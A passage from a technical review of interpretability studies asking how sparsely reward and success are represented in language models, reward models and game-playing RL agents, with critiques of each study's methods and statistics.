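A harder task used rewards based on people's ratings of how positive individual words are. The probe gave 76% to 92% of words the correct sign, but its ranking of words barely matched the ratings. The rank correlation was 0.02 to 0.09 in the three models, compared with −0.04 for an untrained predictor. Removing features that GPT-4 had judged relevant lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and left it unchanged in the third. These small drops are hard to interpret without knowing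 the effect of removing other features.

The study also provides no evidence that a few features are enough. According to the paper's formula, the SAE outputs are reconstructions with as many entries as the original vectors, and the probe used all of those entries.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, present stronger evidence. They had Llama 3 70B play a simple game in which each episode consisted of two left-or-right choices and ended with points. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier episodes in its prompt. Its choices resembled those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value for each action and corrects it using TD errors.

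The researchers trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features for each of the model's 80 layers and compared the features with the TD errors of the Q-learning algorithm. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 and so accounts for about a third of the variance in the TD error.

A search through 1.3 million features will turn up some matches by luck, but probably none this close. The researchers ran the game 100 times, with 60 choices in each run. Even if each run counted as only one independent observation, the best of 1.3 million noise features would typically have a correlation just under 0.5.

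Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse and less like Q-learning. Multiplying it by −10 weakened the representations of values and TD errors in later layers. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of an agent in a grid. Zeroing four features whose correlations with the TD error were at least 0.75 made these predictions worse, while zeroing control features hardly changed them.

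The controls were the features least correlated with the TD error in the same layers. Only a few dozen features per SAE varied during the tasks, so the controls may have been nearly inactive, in which case removing them would have had little effect. A stricter control would be a feature that is equally active but unrelated to the TD error.

In the third task, which involved no reward, the model read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a graph and predicted the next word. The TD error here measured changes in which words to expect later. Zeroing the best-matching feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%; the maximum possible was 25%. The correlation with TD errors recovered in the layers soon after the removed feature, so other parts of the model could apparently supply the signal. Because the feature mattered in a task without reward, such features may belong to a general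 mechanism for learning from prediction errors.

Demircan and colleagues found similar correlations in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, although both models played the game worse. Each SAE feature depends on all 8,192 coordinates of the layer, so these results support TD-error directions but not single coordinates that encode TD error, such as the "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues report.

### A grammar circuit of about 200 neurons

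Researchers often train SAEs because they expect individual neurons to be too entangled to study directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

They measured this preference, $m$, as the difference between the two verbs' logits. To score a neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural by the sensitivity of $m$ to that neuron. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit $C$, set all other MLP neurons to their average values, and calculated

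$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every neuron is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the other neurons intact. A result near 0 on this test, which they call completeness, means that the other neurons cannot replace the circuit.

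About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons. Circuits of SAE features needed a similar number of features. With an older scoring method, circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons.

MLP outputs are added to the residual stream and share its coordinates, and they are only one matrix multiplication away from the neurons. Choosing to measure a signal in the neurons or in the outputs can therefore change how sparse it looks by a factor of 100. This makes MLP neurons a promising place to look for a compact reward signal, which a study of residual-stream coordinates could miss.

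The grammar circuit result does not imply that information about reward is sparse among MLP neurons. The grammar test depends on one choice between two verbs, while success in mathematics can depend on hundreds of tokens. The completeness result also shows that few other neurons could take over the grammar circuit's role. Information about hallucination in medical answers was more redundant, since random sets of a few hundred neurons predicted it as well as chosen sets did.

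The method traces back from an output, but a model does not normally output its chance of success. A researcher could ask the model whether it will solve a problem and trace the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". That would identify the neurons that contribute to the model's stated forecast, which may not be the ones that affect how it reasons.

### Massive activations

Massive activations can make an SAE look more accurate than it is. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, these activations put about 99.9% of the variance in a single direction. Their SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most information about the text is likely to be.

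They also make the features that seem most important unreliable. Many combinations of features can rebuild the dominant direction equally well, and each training run finds a different one. The parts of these features that point in other directions cancel out, so removing one feature leaves some of those parts uncancelled and damages the model's predictions. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in a second training run.

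Delisle and Tan corrected this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

When the sparse probes used 20 features averaged over each text, the correction changed their mean accuracy across the four tasks by less than one point in every model. This makes sense because the researchers chose features for these probes by how well each predicted the label, and the dominant direction alone predicted the label little better than guessing. For probes that read only the last token, as those of Xu and colleagues do, the correction raised accuracy by 5.9 points in Pythia-160M and 2.2 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but changed it by less than one point in the other six models. The confound is therefore a bigger problem for choosing features to ablate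 than for testing whether a few features can predict an outcome.

### The cost of a learned basis

A probe on one SAE feature has a single input, but computing that input in Qwen2.5-7B takes a weight for each of the 3,584 coordinates. If the feature predicts success, this is evidence that success can be read along one direction, but it doesn't show that a few coordinates are enough. The same is true of reward models built on SAE features. Using the SAE also requires first learning about 103 million encoder and decoder weights, while a probe on 36 coordinates needs only a list of which ones to read.

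A larger dictionary also gives more chances for a feature to correlate with success by luck. In the earlier example with 400 problems, the best noise coordinate's correlation with success would rise from 0.19 to about 0.20 with 16,384 noise features, and to about 0.25 with a million. The increase is small, and testing on new problems can reveal these chance correlations.

Testing a feature on new problems from the same dataset does not reveal whether it tracks a quirk of that dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The machine-written texts in that dataset ended with a period more often than the human ones. A dictionary with a million entries is likely to contain detectors for many such quirks, including any that happen to separate easy mathematics problems from hard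 ones.

A predictive feature may also be specific to one training run. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, between 32% and 56% of all the features in a dictionary had no close match in a second run. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, built artificial activations from known features to test whether SAEs would recover them. The directions learned by one common type of SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 true features, but only 0.23 when there were 9,216. Their method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation, recovered nearly all the features in every setting.

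A researcher who finds a feature that predicts reward can train a second dictionary from a different random start and check whether it contains a feature that has nearly the same direction and predicts reward equally well on new problems.

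## Reward models and reinforcement-learning agents

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one score instead of a next token. Developers use it to grade answers while they train other models. Researchers know where the information about reward is in a reward model, whereas they have to search for it in an ordinary language model's activations. Agents that learn to play a game using its points as reward allow another direct test, because some are small enough to study unit by unit.

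### One direction by design

At the last layer, a standard reward model computes its score $r$ with a linear head:

$$r = w\cdot h + b = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the final token, after a last normalization step, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In *reward-lens*, a paper on software for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) therefore treats $w$ as the natural axis for the whole analysis, which can be found without fitting a probe.

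Developers usually train the model on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

This has the same form as the posterior in the argument from Bayes' rule. If the two answers come in random order, the prior log-odds are zero, and $r(A)-r(B)$ is the model's estimate of the log-likelihood ratio for whether people prefer A. So a reward model reduces a binary outcome to one number, but only because its head has a single output. This isn't evidence that a network without such a head would do the same, and it doesn't show how many coordinates the number depends on.

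### The effective number of contributors

Coordinate $i$ contributes the product $c_i = w_i h_i$ to the score. One way to count the coordinates that matter is the effective number of contributors,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

The effective number of coordinates equals 1 if a single coordinate contributes the whole score and $k$ if $k$ coordinates contribute equal amounts and the rest contribute nothing. For example, if five coordinates contribute 4, 1, 1, −1 and 0, the score is 5 and the effective number is $(4+1+1+1)^2/(16+1+1+1) = 49/19 \approx 2.6$.

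The formula works better on the difference between two answers, $c_i = w_i(h_i^A - h_i^B)$, than on a single answer. An outlier coordinate that adds 50 to the score of every text would push the effective number for a single answer toward 1, even though it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Taking the difference cancels both this constant contribution and $b$.

The effective number of coordinates can be at most the total number, but it would be well below that even for a head with no concentration at all. With 4,096 coordinates, and with weights and differences drawn independently from Gaussian distributions, it would be about 1,660, which is the baseline for judging a real reward model.

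The measure can also understate how many coordinates matter. One contribution of 10 and a thousand contributions of 0.01 give an effective number of 4, even though the small ones make up half the score. Like every count of coordinates, the measure depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes so that one lies along $w$ would make the effective number 1.

The effective number describes how many coordinates the head uses to compute the score, so it can be large even when a few coordinates are enough to predict the score. If the head averaged all 3,584 coordinates of the redundant code described earlier, in which every coordinate repeats the same noisy signal, more than 2,200 of them would count as contributors to the difference in score between two texts. Yet a probe that averaged 36 random coordinates would account for about 90% of the variation in the score among successes, and the same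 among failures.

### Where the score forms

Nadaf also divided the score by network component. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the attention modules and MLP blocks, so multiplying each term by $w$ splits the score exactly among them. Nadaf studied two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of better and worse answers.

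In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the better and worse answers first reached half its final size about nine-tenths of the way through the 32 layers. In ArmoRM it did so earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the point varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities separately and weights them according to the prompt. It therefore has no single fixed $w$, so the analysis used the average of its 19 directions. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models.

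Even when the rise along $w$ comes late, an earlier layer could already hold the information along a different direction, which later layers then rotate toward $w$. Probes trained separately at each layer would show whether this happens.

A block's contribution to a reward model's score is a poor guide to how much the score changes when the block's output is replaced. Nadaf tested this with one pair of answers for each quality, such as helpfulness, replacing each block's output for the better answer with its output for the worse one. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the last MLP block contributed the most (5.6 points), but replacing the first MLP block's output had the largest effect (30.3 points).

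The average helpfulness gap in that model is only 6.4 points, so an effect of 30 looks more like disruption than a transfer of the worse answer's low score. The same doubt applies to the ablations by Xu and colleagues in layers 2 to 5.

Comparing $w$ with six directions for properties of text, such as confidence and agreement, hints at what $w$ combines. In Skywork-Reward, their cosine similarities to $w$ were between 0.25 and 0.34, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Confidence and hedging are near-opposites, but both had positive similarities, so the directions probably share something broader, such as general quality. Adding each direction to the residual stream raised the score linearly, with a slope 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine in all six cases. A linear head would produce this pattern by itself if the directions were added near the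 output, so the linearity is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

Nadaf mentions, but did not run, an experiment that would test sparsity directly by checking whether a small set of SAE features accounts for most of the variation in the score. Finding the effective number by coordinate would take less compute, since it requires one pass through the model per answer.

### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

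Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for MLP neurons tied to one kind of preference. They trained reward models from six small language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, using preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 54 reward models. In each, they ranked the neurons by average activation on texts of the matching kind and kept the top 10%.

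This set contains about 3,700 neurons in the smallest GPT-2, while the studies of hallucination neurons worked with as few as nine. The ranking also does not depend on which answer people preferred, so it includes neurons that are highly active on every text, whether or not they affect the score.

Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average, and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7. It had more effect than zeroing random neurons at every set size tested, except in GPT-2 Large, where it changed little. Random neurons are a lenient control, because zeroing changes a neuron with a high average activation much more than one with a low average. Tanwar and Atanasova also tried replacing activations with their averages, but the results varied more between models, so they continued to use zeros.

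They conclude that the neurons promote their own objective and often suppress the opposite one, because accuracy on the opposite objective's tasks tended to rise. The table gives accuracy in percent on two harmlessness tasks from XSTest, a set of prompts, some of which a model should refuse and others it should answer despite their alarming words. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Should refuse: before | After | Should answer: before | After |
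|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on harmlessness | 98.7 | 71.2 | 5.8 | 32.8 |
| Trained on helpfulness | 11.5 | 27.5 | 91.4 | 70.1 |

All four accuracies moved toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing, as did both models' accuracies on the other six harmlessness tasks. Noisier scores would produce this pattern, because noise lowers accuracy where a model was mostly right and raises it where the model was mostly wrong. Removing the neurons also moved the scores of preferred and rejected answers closer to zero, which fits the same explanation. The rise on the opposite objective is therefore poor evidence of suppression.

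For models trained on both objectives, about half of the neurons on the helpfulness and harmlessness lists were shared, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. Tanwar and Atanasova put the shared neurons at under 5% of the total. Zeroing the shared neurons in these models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the neurons found on only one list lowered scores by at most 1.2.

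They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-objective models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the two sources mostly changed accuracy in opposite directions, with an average agreement of −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, agreement was close to zero for both shared and random neurons. So the same neurons can raise one kind of reward or another depending on their values, and knowing which neurons are important tells us little about what they encode.

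### A reward model built on SAE features

Instead of looking for sparsity in a finished reward model, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built it in. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each text sequence. They discarded the layers above it and computed the reward directly from the feature scores:

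$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Training on preference data updated the head and the layers below but left the encoder frozen. The version made from an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active on any text. The effective number cannot exceed the number of nonzero contributions, so it is at most 192 for a single answer.

The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 71.8 for the ordinary Skywork-Reward model, which is nearly twice its size. Much of the lead comes from one of the six categories, questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 79.6 and the ordinary model scored 71.7. Its average over the other five categories was 72.4, compared with 71.7, and the ordinary model did better on factuality and safety. So a sparse reward head reduces accuracy little or not at all. It is less certain how much the sparse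 head improves accuracy, because the natural control would be the same half-depth Llama with an ordinary linear head.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version that replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer, and it scored 68.4. The trained dictionary therefore improves the score by more than the extra parameters alone would.

They also multiplied the head's weight on a single safety-related feature. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and barely changed on the rest of the benchmark. Editing a weight can only affect texts on which its feature is active, so this result shows that the feature is selective. Such a targeted edit would be much harder with a coordinate that is nonzero on every text.

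However, only the features' activity is sparse. The head has a weight for all 65,536 features, and computing any one of them still requires all 4,096 coordinates.

### A Pong agent with three active units

The most extreme sparsity appears in an agent trained on a video game. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents to play Atari games with image-processing layers that kept their random starting weights. These layers turn four video frames into 3,136 fixed features. Training adjusts only the parts that come after them, which are two successive layers of 64 units each and two outputs, one that chooses actions and one that estimates value. Value here means the points the agent can expect from now on, not a probability.

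One agent learned to play Pong at expert level with three active units in the first trained layer, although the training did not penalize using many units. A unit counts as active if its average output exceeds 0.01. The agent won by about 19 points in games played to 21.

| Unit | Separation of the three actions | Share of variance in value explained alone |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 47 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
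| 54 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

A small nonlinear network that took all three units as input explained 99.3% of the variance in value. The single-unit figures come from linear fits, so the increase to 99.3% reflects the switch to a nonlinear readout as well as the extra units. With that caveat, the three units appear to predict reward together but not individually.

The second, more serious qualification is that the target was the agent's own value estimate, which the agent computes from this layer. Because the other 61 units are almost inactive, the estimate is nearly a function of the three remaining units, and any flexible enough readout should recover it. A stricter test would use those three units to predict the points the agent goes on to win.

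Removing unit 54 cut the average result from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton explains the drop by calling the unit a value encoder, since it barely distinguishes between the actions. But a trained agent of this kind picks its moves from the action output and doesn't use the value output during play. The drop therefore shows that the choice of action depends on unit 54, not that the agent uses its value estimate to choose moves. The unit may work in combination with the other two, much as coordinate B was useful only alongside A.

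Removing all the active units gave every Pong agent a score of −21, the worst possible. Keeping them and zeroing the rest had little effect. Both results are unsurprising, because an agent without its active units gets no information about the game, and the other units were already close to zero.

### Agents that use more units

The three-unit agent is the sparsest that plays well. Agents with one or two active units, trained with different software, lost by 1 to 12 points on average. Other frozen-feature agents trained on the same version of Pong as the three-unit agent used four to eight units and also scored highly.

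Norton made the game less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action 25% of the time, phasing the repeats in during training. Three agents trained this way used 5, 7 and 11 units and won by 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7 points. The table shows how the number of units used depends on the game and on whether the image layers are trained.

| Game | Active units of 64, frozen image layers | Active units of 64, trained image layers |
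|---|---|---|
| Pong, no repeats | 3–8 | 58–64 |
| Pong, repeats phased in | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout, with repeats | 17–25 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders, with repeats | 42 | 61 |

The results in the last column most limit how far the findings apply to language models. When every layer was trained, as in a language model, the sparsity nearly disappeared, even in Pong. Norton suggests that trainable image layers can create features for every unit, while frozen ones provide only the few useful directions they contain by chance.

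The choice of game also limits the finding. Two paddles and a ball take roughly five numbers to describe, so a few units can hold nearly everything an agent needs, including the value, whereas a mathematics problem has no such short description. The agents are also a selected group, because in the version with phased-in repeats, only three of about 20 frozen-feature agents passed an early screening.

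It is also unclear whether the small number of units is a response to reward. In the three agents with phased-in repeats, the count settled within 15 to 30 million training steps, and the agents began to win only 35 to 105 million steps later. Some units may have switched off early and stayed off, because a unit of this type receives no further updates once it outputs zero on every input.

In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, one agent scored 21 with no active units. Pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65% of the best score, so a low number of active units in this game can mean that the agent's actions don't depend on the screen.

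Norton also counted directions instead of units, using the participation ratio. It has the same form as the effective number, with the variances $\lambda_i$ along the activation's principal directions in place of the contributions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

In Breakout with repeats, a fully trained agent had 51 active units in the first layer and a participation ratio of 3.6 in the output of the second. Agents with frozen image layers had 17 to 25 active units and ratios of 10 to 17. The fully trained agent used more units but fewer directions. However, this result comes from a single fully trained agent, and the difference in participation ratio almost disappeared without repeats.

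### Reward and punishment in a maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, looked for activation directions that represent reward and punishment in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train several models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. Some tiles brought a reward, some a punishment and some neither. They computed a reward vector from the trained models by taking the average activation for choices that lead to rewarded tiles and subtracting the average for the other choices. They computed a punishment vector in the same way.

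The reward and punishment vectors were nearly opposite. Some of this opposition comes from the method, because each vector subtracts an average that includes the other group. If the average activations for reward, punishment and neutral choices were equally far apart, the cosine between the vectors would be −0.5. But the vectors stayed opposite when the researchers subtracted only the neutral choices, even though equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5. Reward and punishment therefore seem to be two ends of one axis.

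Outside the maze, adding the punishment vector to a model's activations made it refuse more, express more uncertainty, describe its own state more negatively and abandon lines of reasoning excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The axis also separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. This connects it to the kind of binary reward that Xu and colleagues study.

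These vectors also worked in the same models before any maze training. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an existing representation of functional welfare, their term for how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything. The effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, so the axis can emerge without a reward signal. The overlap between value coordinates before and after reinforcement learning is also consistent with the axis originating in pretraining.

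As with the hallucination neurons, opposite effects at the two ends of the axis are better causal evidence than a collapse. They still don't show that the model uses the axis as a forecast, because a model that refuses and backtracks more may also solve fewer problems.

An axis of this kind is low-dimensional but need not be sparse in its coordinates, because the difference between two averages is generally nonzero in all of them.

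When a researcher finds a reward direction by subtracting average activations on failures from those on successes, a small effective number of contributing coordinates does not prove that the direction is sparse. Suppose that one outlier coordinate differs by 2 between success and failure, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the other 3,583 coordinates each differ by 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Every coordinate then predicts success equally well by itself, but the effective number of contributors to the gap along this direction is 1.8 because the outlier has a larger scale. In a reward head, this would be a real finding, since the large products of weight and activation do make up the score. For a direction found by averaging, researchers should first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
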